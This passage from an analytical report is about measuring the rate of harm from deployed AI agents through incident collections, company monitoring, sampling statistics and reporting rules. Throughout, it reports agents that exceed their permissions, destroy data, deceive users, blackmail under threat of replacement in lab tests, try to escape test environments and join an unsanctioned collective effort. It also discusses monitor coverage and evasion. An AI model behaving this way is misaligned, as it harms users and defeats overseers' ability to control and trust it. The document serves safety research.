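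Direct measures of use also show fast growth, though each covers only a small part of the market. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic reported in a later usage study that signs of coding agents appear in over twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. With growth this fast, an estimate of expected harm based on last year's traffic could easily be several times too low.

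### Collections of incidents

More runs would produce more incidents even if agents behaved no worse. If reports doubled in a year when the number of runs grew 4.6-fold, the number of reports per run would fall by more than half. The number of reports also depends on whether people notice what happened and tell anyone:

reports = runs × incidents per run × P(noticed) × P(published | noticed) × P(collected | published)

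A collection supplies only the number on the left.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a website with 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. It draws on public posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, which a language model labeled. The published figures leave out the posts from X and include only reports the model labeled with high confidence. According to the site, the reports are not verified events. The table shows how the model rated the harm.

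| Severity | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing | 27 | 0.7% |

These shares are not a reliable estimate of the severity factor in the expected-harm formula, because people report some kinds of incidents more often than others. The collection has about 12 negligible reports for each severe one. If users were 100 times as likely to post about a severe incident as a negligible one, the real ratio would be about 1,200 to 1. The bias could also go the other way, since a company that has lost customer data may not want to discuss it on a public forum. Most of the sources are places where programmers talk to each other, so an agent that mishandled invoices would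 be unlikely to appear in the collection.

The next table converts the 3,607 reports into incidents per run under different assumptions, all invented, to show how little the total constrains the rate.

| Share of incidents that reach the collection | If there were 100 million runs | If there were 10 billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.36% | 0.0036% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36% | 0.36% |

A rate of 36% is hard to believe, but nothing in the collection itself rules out the other three figures.

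Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a much smaller list of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The list had 59 cases by October 30, 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The cases took place between July 2025 and September 2026, and range from agents that left their test environments to attacks on software that other companies depend on. Most are better documented than a forum post, although many disclosures leave out basic details.

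The list is always out of date, because the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. If that delay is typical, only about half of the incidents that began on August 21 were public by October 30, and a smaller share of later ones. An apparent fall in recent months would therefore be weak evidence that incidents are becoming less common. The true median is probably longer than 70 days, since the incidents that take longest to disclose are not yet on the list.

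The number of publicly known incidents also depends on companies' disclosure policies. In September 2026, OpenAI published six incidents at once, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A competitor with no such policy would add nothing to a public list, however its agents behaved. Ranking companies by their number of listed incidents would therefore penalize the ones that disclose them.

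The largest count, and the least detailed, comes from *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes came from both internal tests and real use, and in some of the tests the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Some of the models' attempts failed, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused any real-world harm.

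Mills also reported that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Dividing the number of episodes by the number of runs would not give a meaningful rate, because some of the episodes happened outside those tests and nobody has published either number exactly. The article mentions one proper rate. In tests where Claude Opus 5.5 could not solve the task any other way, it tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs. Because the rate covers only those tests, it does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

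### Monitoring inside AI companies

A company that monitors its own agents can count all their runs, including those without incidents. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its employees' coding agents over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model. None set off the highest alert, which is for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming.

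If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of runs that warranted the highest alert would be about one in 6.7 million, assuming the runs were independent and the monitor missed nothing.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not, which is some evidence about how much it missed. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, catching all of them would still be consistent with missing up to 14% of such cases. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous misbehavior, which should be easy for a monitor to catch. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher's LessWrong post about the system, made a similar objection and asked how the monitor performs against attacks designed to evade it.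 The researcher replied that OpenAI's models do not yet seem able to control their written reasoning, so any plans for such an attack should be visible to a monitor.

The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups, so it was not a random sample of all traffic. Out of 20 million runs, the monitor would miss 20,000. That gap is small for most purposes, but it matters when looking for an event that happens once in a million runs.

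Alert rates also depend on what triggers an alert. In the replays for GPT-6 Astra's release, flags for severe actions were far more common than these moderate alerts, although severe actions would be expected to be rarer. The models, tasks and severity scales had all changed, so the two sets of figures don't show whether behavior got worse.

### Overeagerness, accidents and acts under threat

An agent can cause harm by accident, because it misunderstood a request or made a mistake. It can also be overeager and exceed its permissions to finish the user's task. Blackmail in a laboratory test differs from both because the agent acts against the people it works for to prevent a loss to itself or its goal. An estimate of expected harm has to treat the three separately, since they arise in different situations and do different amounts of damage.

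Observed incidents are mostly accidents and overeagerness. The collection has 3,607 reports, each of which could have several labels. Overeagerness was the most common label, at 43.4% of reports, followed closely by a catch-all category for other misalignment. Destructive actions appeared in 17.2% and unauthorized access in 6.6%. The site lists no separate figure for blackmail, although the catch-all category could include cases of it.

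Google DeepMind reviewed about one million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events its monitors flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). An OpenAI researcher wrote in March 2026 that the company's models could be too eager to get around restrictions, especially when a user's request inadvertently encouraged it. OpenAI had not yet seen evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

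*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the post accompanying the user-report collection of the same name, attributes overeagerness to training. It argues that training has, on balance, rewarded models more for finishing a task than for leaving it undone to respect a safeguard. It puts the worst losses at thousands of dollars and argues that they are this small only because people still give agents small jobs. The user reports can't confirm the training explanation, because users see what an agent did but not how its developer trained it. But the point about small jobs is a good reason not to assume that future losses will be as small as past ones.

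Agents can also cause serious accidents without any conflict or threat. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Overeager agents sometimes mislead users about what they do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Of these, 25 had elements of both, and in 5 the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR took 18 of the cases from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It included only the most interesting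 cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating, so 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate the share of overeager acts that involve deception.

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR also says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

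Self-preservation is rare in these records, as we would expect if agents rarely face a threat. Without a conflict or a threat, models almost never blackmailed anyone or leaked documents in Anthropic's 2025 control runs. But the records do not show that the same agents would behave well under threat, because nobody knows how many of them faced one. If only 10 of 20 million monitored runs contained a plan to replace the agent, a model that committed sabotage in 5% of such runs would have a 60% chance of committing none in those 10.

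### When many runs form one incident

METR reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in a testing program in July 2026 joined one unsanctioned effort. The AI Incident Database records the effort as a single incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports, most of them news articles and company statements. The database groups similar cases under the first one reported, which suits a catalogue but means that incident counts can't be converted into run counts. The 59 cases on Manifold's list could involve 59 misbehaving agents or several thousand.

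Counting the agents individually would not give a reliable rate either, because their decisions were not independent. If the program launched 30,000 agents, about 4% of them took part. If it was one of 100 similar programs and nothing comparable happened in the other 99, the overall rate would be 0.04%. An investigator who picked ten of the programs at random would examine 300,000 runs, but would still have a 90% chance of finding no participants and a 10% chance of finding a rate of 0.4%, ten times too high.

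A shared cause can produce this kind of burst. Observers therefore need to cover many separate deployments to estimate expected harm, and a million runs from one company's standard setup may carry less information than they appear to.

### What silence shows

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no blackmail by agents in real use, and Anthropic again described the failures in its 2026 follow-up as experimental and not as real-world incidents. How much this tells us depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed. If λ is the expected number of harmful acts and d is the chance that any one of them comes to light, then

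P(no reports) = e^(−λd)

when the acts are independent. This probability falls to 5% when λ is about 3/d. If every act comes to light, a year without reports makes it unlikely that the expected number is above 3. If only one in 100 does, the limit is 300.

The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that agents have never committed blackmail, but it is a good reason to think that they don't do so routinely. If 1,000 cases were expected each year, each with the same 1-in-100 chance of discovery, the probability of a year with no discovered cases would be about 1 in 22,000.

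There are several reasons to think d is low. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies lack the systems to monitor agents at the scale they now use them. A bank that recorded every step its agents took would face impractical storage and processing costs, and the records are scattered among companies that do not share them. Real-time checks by another AI model can also be expensive. Anthropic's first version of such a check raised the cost of running a model by more than 20%, although a later version, which examines only suspicious cases closely, cut this to about 1%. People then have to review the alerts, and Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts get thousands of alerts a day and regularly miss important ones.

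Developers also see only part of what deployed agents do. Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests that come from the same agent, so a harmful plan carried out over many steps might look harmless at each step. Anthropic would then depend on its customers to notice and report the plan.

The chance of discovery also varies with the act. A user will notice a deleted folder and may soon complain about it. An executive whom an agent has blackmailed has good reason to keep quiet, and an agent that sabotages a project may disguise the change as an honest mistake. If 10% of overeager acts and 0.1% of acts under threat were discovered and reported, equal numbers of each would produce 100 times as many reports of overeagerness. Overeagerness may really be more common, but this difference probably explains some of its predominance among known incidents.

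### Why alarms are not harm

Companies that sell monitoring software publish much higher figures. Techzine reported that Codenotary's system monitors more than three million interactions by its customers' agents every day and flags about 7% of them, or around 210,000.

An alarm means an interaction matched one of the system's criteria. Some criteria cover serious problems, such as exposed passwords or attempts to act outside approved limits. Others cover agents that retry too often or use an unusual amount of computing, which may cost money but harms nobody. The figure also includes signs that an outsider tried to manipulate an agent, whether or not the attempt worked. Codenotary has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and it describes the flagged events only as potentially unsafe or non-compliant.

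Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real harm is rare:

alarm rate = P(alarm | harm) × harm rate + P(alarm | no harm) × (1 − harm rate)

If one interaction in 100,000 were harmful, three million interactions would include 30 harmful ones. A monitor that caught all 30 and flagged 7% of the rest would raise about 210,000 alarms, and only about one in 7,000 would involve real harm. A monitor that missed all 30 but flagged the same share of the rest would have almost the same alarm rate, so a customer couldn't use that rate to tell the two monitors apart.

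To find out, somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the alarms and a sample of the interactions that raised none. Most companies couldn't review every alarm. At one minute each, 210,000 alarms would occupy about 440 people for eight hours a day.

Codenotary's percentage is also measured per interaction, so it could not be used as a misbehavior rate per run even if every alarm were correct. If every run had 50 interactions, each with an independent 7% chance of an alarm, 97% of runs would contain at least one alarm. Alarms probably cluster, so the real share is likely to be lower.

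## The data that an estimate would need

To estimate the expected harm from its agents, a company would need a record for each factor in the formula. No single party is likely to have all of these records.

| Factor | Record | Usual holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Totals by type of job, model version and length | Developer, deploying company | Separate requests are hard to join into runs |
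| Goal conflict | Label: could the agent meet its goal without breaking an instruction, rule or wish? | Deploying company | The rule may not be in the log |
| Threat, given conflict | Label: had the agent read about a loss to itself or its goal? | Deploying company, developer for a short time | The evidence is in private messages |
| Opportunity, given both | Permissions and approval steps at the time of the run | Deploying company, user | Settings change and are often in another system |
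| Misbehavior, given all three | Actions taken and their results | Developer, deploying company | An agent may disguise what it did |
| Harm, given misbehavior | Blocked actions, refused approvals, response times | Deploying company | Real cases are rare |
| Average severity | Losses, including those of outsiders | Deploying company, users, victims | Losses appear late |

Srivastava notes that each factor needs its own kind of evidence. A failure rate has to be measured under a stated mix of operating conditions, the effect of safeguards has to come from tests that begin with a failure, and severity has to come from evidence about consequences.

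### Labels, drills and losses

Run totals are the easiest record to share because they don't contain anything that anyone wrote. They need a breakdown by type of job, since a total of 10 million runs is of little use if nobody knows how many of those runs involved paying invoices.

The three conditions are harder to label. A developer who reads an invoice agent's log will see no conflict if the company's rule about second signatures is in a staff handbook that the agent never opened. The labels should therefore distinguish conflicts that existed from conflicts the agent had read about. The two have different misbehavior rates, as the mailbox experiments showed.

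Whoever assigns the labels should not see how the run ended. A reviewer who knows that an agent blackmailed an executive will easily find a threat and an opportunity in the emails, but might have missed both if the agent had just filed the emails.

Users have some of the evidence on opportunity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a proposal for investigating harmful events, points out that users may know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent when its developer does not. It suggests that developers ask users to volunteer this information, much as many software companies ask for information after a crash.

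A company can measure its safeguards without waiting for real misbehavior. It could stage 100 forged approvals and count how many get through. If ten do, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5% to 18%, which is precise compared with what anyone knows about exposure. But the estimate depends on how realistic the staged forgeries are, and a capable agent might hide its own more carefully.

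Losses are hard to trace. A company may not discover one until an audit months later, and its accounts will probably not identify the run that caused it. The company may never hear of a loss to someone outside it.

### Privacy, retention and cost

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deploying companies store complete inputs and outputs by default for a limited period. They cite Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to keep this data for 30 days, or up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

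Thirty days is short compared with the median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure on Manifold's list. A developer that caught an incident early could keep the log of that run. But calculating a rate also requires the logs of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and those would probably be gone by the time outsiders heard about the incident. The developer's sample would also exclude customers with zero-retention agreements. If those customers tend to have the most sensitive data, the sample would leave out some of the most important opportunities.

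A company could label each run before deleting it. When the run ended, a classifier would answer three yes-or-no questions about conflict, threat and opportunity, and the company would keep only the answers, the type of job and the model version. This would take almost no storage, but nobody could recheck the labels or apply a new definition of a threat to old runs.

Publishing the totals raises another privacy problem. Developers often leave out groups that come from only a few customers, as Anthropic did in its study of tool calls. This would remove the rare cases that an exposure estimate needs. Companies could avoid this by pooling their counts before publication.

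Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents in more detail and other agents in less, to reduce the cost of keeping records. They point to computer networks, where operators may log only one packet in every 1,000. That fraction would be far too small for a random sample of agent runs. In the invented example, with 10 exposed runs among 10 million, a company that kept one run in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of keeping any exposed run. It would also have to keep whole runs, because a sample of single steps could include the threat from one run and the opportunity from another.

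Srikumar and Nguyen also call for a common format for agent records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and which data it accessed. Those items would help estimate opportunity and actions. The records would also need to include the agent's goal and what it had read about its own future.

### How many runs a random sample needs

Suppose one run in a million is exposed, meaning that the three conditions occur together in it. A random sample of n runs has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one exposed run, where p is the exposure rate. The relative standard error of the estimated rate, which is its typical sampling error as a share of p, is about 1/√(np), so it depends only on np, the expected number of exposed runs.

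| Runs in the sample | Expected exposed runs | Chance of at least one | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Seeing one case proves that the situation occurs but isn't enough to estimate precisely how often. If a sample of 3 million runs contained exactly one case, the 95% confidence interval for the exposure rate would be from about one in 120 million to one in 540,000.

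Human reviewers could not read samples of this size. At one minute per run, reading 3 million runs would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

A company with 10 million runs a year could not find 100 exposed runs in a year even if it labeled every run. It would know that year's count exactly, but a count of 10 would still have a standard error of 32% as a forecast for the next year. To reach 100, it would have to wait ten years or pool its data with other companies, which would all have to define the conditions in the same way.

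### What a classifier can and cannot do

An automated classifier could read the runs instead. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, it would flag about 1,000 of them for each true case. A company that counted every flagged run as exposed would overstate the exposure rate about 1,000-fold.

Subtracting the expected number of false flags would not solve this. If the company knew the false-positive rate only to within a tenth of its value, that number could be off by as much as 100 per million runs, far more than the single true case it is trying to find.

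But people can review the flags. If each flag or run takes one minute, reviewing a thousand flags takes about 17 hours, compared with 17,000 hours to read all million runs. At that rate, one person could review even the 100,000 flags from a sample of 100 million runs in less than a working year.

Missed cases are harder to correct for than false flags. If the classifier recognizes only half of the exposed runs, the estimate will be half the true rate, however carefully people review the flags. To find the missed cases, reviewers would have to search the unflagged runs, where only one in 2 million is exposed. The company could instead insert artificial cases and count how many the classifier catches, but a threat written for this purpose may be easier to spot than a vague remark in a real mailbox.

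### Sampling where the conditions are likely

Stratified sampling can make the task much smaller. A company divides its runs into groups, or strata, samples more heavily from those where it expects the conditions to occur, and corrects for this afterwards:

exposure rate = Σₕ Wₕ × rₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of all runs in stratum h, and rₕ is the exposure rate in the sample from that stratum.

Suppose 1% of runs come from agents that can move money or read other people's mail, and that all exposed runs are among them. One in 10,000 of these high-access runs would then be exposed. A sample of about 30,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including an exposed run, and a sample of 1 million would estimate the exposure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Sampling from all runs would require 100 times as many runs for each result.

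*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used this method to study security flaws in add-on packages for agents. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 packages contained scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample to have enough to analyze. To correct for this, they weighted each package with scripts by 0.29 (0.115/0.40) and each of the others by 1.48 (0.885/0.60), then corrected further for where the packages came from.

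The same study found flaws in 26.1% of packages when it left out the cases its classifier was unsure about, and 29.9% when it counted all of them as flawed. Ambiguous cases would matter far more for a rare condition. If one run in 10,000 were ambiguous and one in a million were clearly exposed, there would be 100 ambiguous runs for each clearly exposed one.

The hundredfold reduction in sample size depends on the other 99% of runs containing no exposed runs, which is hard to verify. Finding none in a sample of 1 million of them would still be consistent with a rate of up to about three per million, three times the overall rate in the example. If a tenth of the exposed runs were outside the high-access group, even the best division of the sample would need about 17 million runs for a 10% standard error, though that is still far fewer than 100 million. A company could also accept an estimate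 that was 10% too low and sample only the high-access runs, but it would be relying on its own judgment that few exposed runs occur elsewhere.

Stratified sampling may not help at all if the strata are poorly chosen. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of a classifier's outputs to check. In one comparison with 100 labels, stratified sampling was no more accurate than random sampling, while choosing cases according to a score cut the error measure to about an eighth. For agents, such a score could combine the value of what an agent can access with signs that its task is blocked.

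Searching for misbehavior is different from estimating its rate. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that picks out actions more common in one group of agents than in others. In one test, where the target behavior made up 1.1% of actions, a reviewer using the tool would have reached the first example at the fourth action, compared with the 91st in a random order. The tool is good for discovering what to count, but a reviewer who follows the tool's order doesn't know each action's chance of being selected, and so can't weight the findings to estimate a rate.

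### Miles as a denominator

Crash counts for driverless cars are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by November 19, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). This could mean that Waymo has the most dangerous cars in the state, or just that it drives most of the miles. Nobody outside the industry can check, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its research, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

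Knowing the miles driven makes it possible to compare crash rates. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo puts its rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate at 3.77.

The miles being compared also have to be driven in similar conditions. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. A company comparing two agents would likewise need to know how many runs each agent had in each type of job.

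Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is hard even with good mileage data. For the study *Rise of the machines*, IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records, then judged from the descriptions which crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles. *Rise of the machines* calls this way of coding crash descriptions unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

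*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to explain what can go wrong when people treat monitoring data as a measure of safety. One problem is an exposure mismatch, where someone compares counts of events without defining how many opportunities there were for them. Another is a domain mismatch, where someone applies a rate outside the conditions it came from. The paper also notes that the operator usually has the best exposure data and an interest in the result, so outsiders need to see how it chose its definitions and benchmarks. The same applies to AI developers, who usually have the best data on how their agents are used and an interest in the result.

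Waymo's freeway problems illustrate the domain mismatch, since the 82% figure covers only surface streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not show how the cars would handle such closures. Freeway mileage would not be enough either, because the denominator should be the number of closures the cars encountered. For an agent, the equivalent is the number of exposed runs.

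### Where the comparison with driving fails

An agent run may take a minute or a week, so companies should report the length of runs along with their number. Suppose one model misbehaves 10 times in a million runs that average 5 steps, and its successor misbehaves 20 times in a million runs that average 50 steps. The rate per run has doubled, while the rate per step has fallen by 80%. Multiplying the rate per run by a forecast of runs gives the expected number of incidents, provided that future runs are as long as the ones measured.

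The stakes also vary more between agent runs than between miles driven. A mile of city driving nearly always puts somebody at risk, while a run that summarizes meeting notes may be unable to do serious damage. A developer could therefore lower its misbehavior rate per run by attracting a lot of trivial work, without making its agents any safer.

Models also change faster than the data accumulate. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that changes to Waymo's software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo at least gathers new data quickly, adding 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At its average rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a rough quarterly estimate. An AI developer would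 need 34 million runs on the same version of its model to see 34 exposed runs if the rate were one in a million. Waymo has the same difficulty with fatal crashes, which are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few for separate statistics on them.

Some old records remain useful when the version changes. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. For example, a new model would invalidate the old misbehavior rate but not a record of what a typical invoice is worth. The exposure rate would need to be at least partly rechecked, because a more capable agent may open messages that its predecessor ignored.

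Finally, a crash usually leaves visible damage, and police reports provide a benchmark for human drivers. No comparable public record shows how often office workers forge approvals per thousand invoices, so even a precise rate for agents would not show whether they are worse than the people they replace.

### What incident reports contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. An incident report would include the exact model and system version, the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers and deploying companies would keep the full logs, including the model's written reasoning, and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also get access to the same version of the model to reconstruct the incident.

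Several causes in their framework overlap with the conditions in this formula, including tasks that conflict with other goals and agents with more access than their work requires. Reports with these details would help researchers build realistic tests and recognize exposed runs, but would not show how many other agents had the same conflict and access without causing an incident.

Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer in risky settings, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident. These logs would be especially useful for estimating exposure because they would include harmless runs from the kinds of work that a stratified sample should emphasize.

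Current disclosures fall far short of this. Across the 59 public incidents that Manifold analyzed, 92% of the core details about the agents' setup were not fully disclosed, IT Brew reported. Those details include the model and version, the system prompt and the reasoning settings. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) came with the exact model and version. Without the version, nobody can match an incident to a laboratory misbehavior rate or to a count of runs, even if both are public.

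Some collections now record more. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* lists what each agent could access, whether a safeguard held and whether anyone suffered real harm, and it separates researchers' demonstrations from harm. This is the right information for estimating the last two factors, but it will make safeguards look worse than they are, because companies have little reason to announce attempts they blocked. METR grades its incidents by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop them. An incident with a high grade may therefore have caused only a small loss, so the grades can't replace a record of damage.

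### Reporting duties

No reporting duty now in force for AI agents appears to require a company to disclose how many times its agents have run. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. These requirements apply only after something has gone wrong.

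The newer US initiatives are voluntary. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three government agencies published practices in October 2026 for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent takes significant actions beyond its limits without instructions from an operator or attacker. The article calls for portable records of near misses that state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organizations has proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Neither proposal, as described, includes a count of uneventful runs.

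Regulators could, in principle, require companies to report denominators. California used to require companies that tested self-driving cars to report their test mileage along with disengagements, when the automation stops driving or a human takes over. Lin and colleagues caution that the resulting rates still did not allow fair comparisons between companies, because they chose different routes and testing strategies. A useful rule for AI agents would therefore require companies to report the number of runs by type of job and level of access, not just a single total.

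### The factor to measure first

The exposure rate should be measured first, because it is the most uncertain part of the estimate and more laboratory tests can't supply it. In the earlier error calculation, knowing the misbehavior rate exactly reduced the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 100 to a factor of 54. Knowing the exposure rate to within a factor of two would reduce it to a factor of about 11, even with the misbehavior rate as uncertain as before.

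Threat has the least evidence of the three conditions, but a separate survey of threats would not show how often they occur together with the other two. Reviewers should label all three together and keep every combination, including opportunities without a threat, which were enough for much of the milder misconduct in AM-Bench.

A company could begin by reading 3,000 runs picked at random, which would take about 50 hours at a minute per run. If none were exposed, the 95% upper bound on the exposure rate would be 0.1%. That is far above one in a million, but it would rule out the most alarming rates.

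Next, the company could use its permission records to find the high-access jobs without anyone reading private messages. It could then label every run in those jobs for a year. In the example with 10 million runs, that would be 100,000 runs, of which about 10 would be exposed if the company had chosen the right jobs. A count of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18, so the company would know the exposure rate to within roughly a factor of two. A classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would add about 100 false flags, and at ten minutes per flag, one person could review them all in less than three working days.
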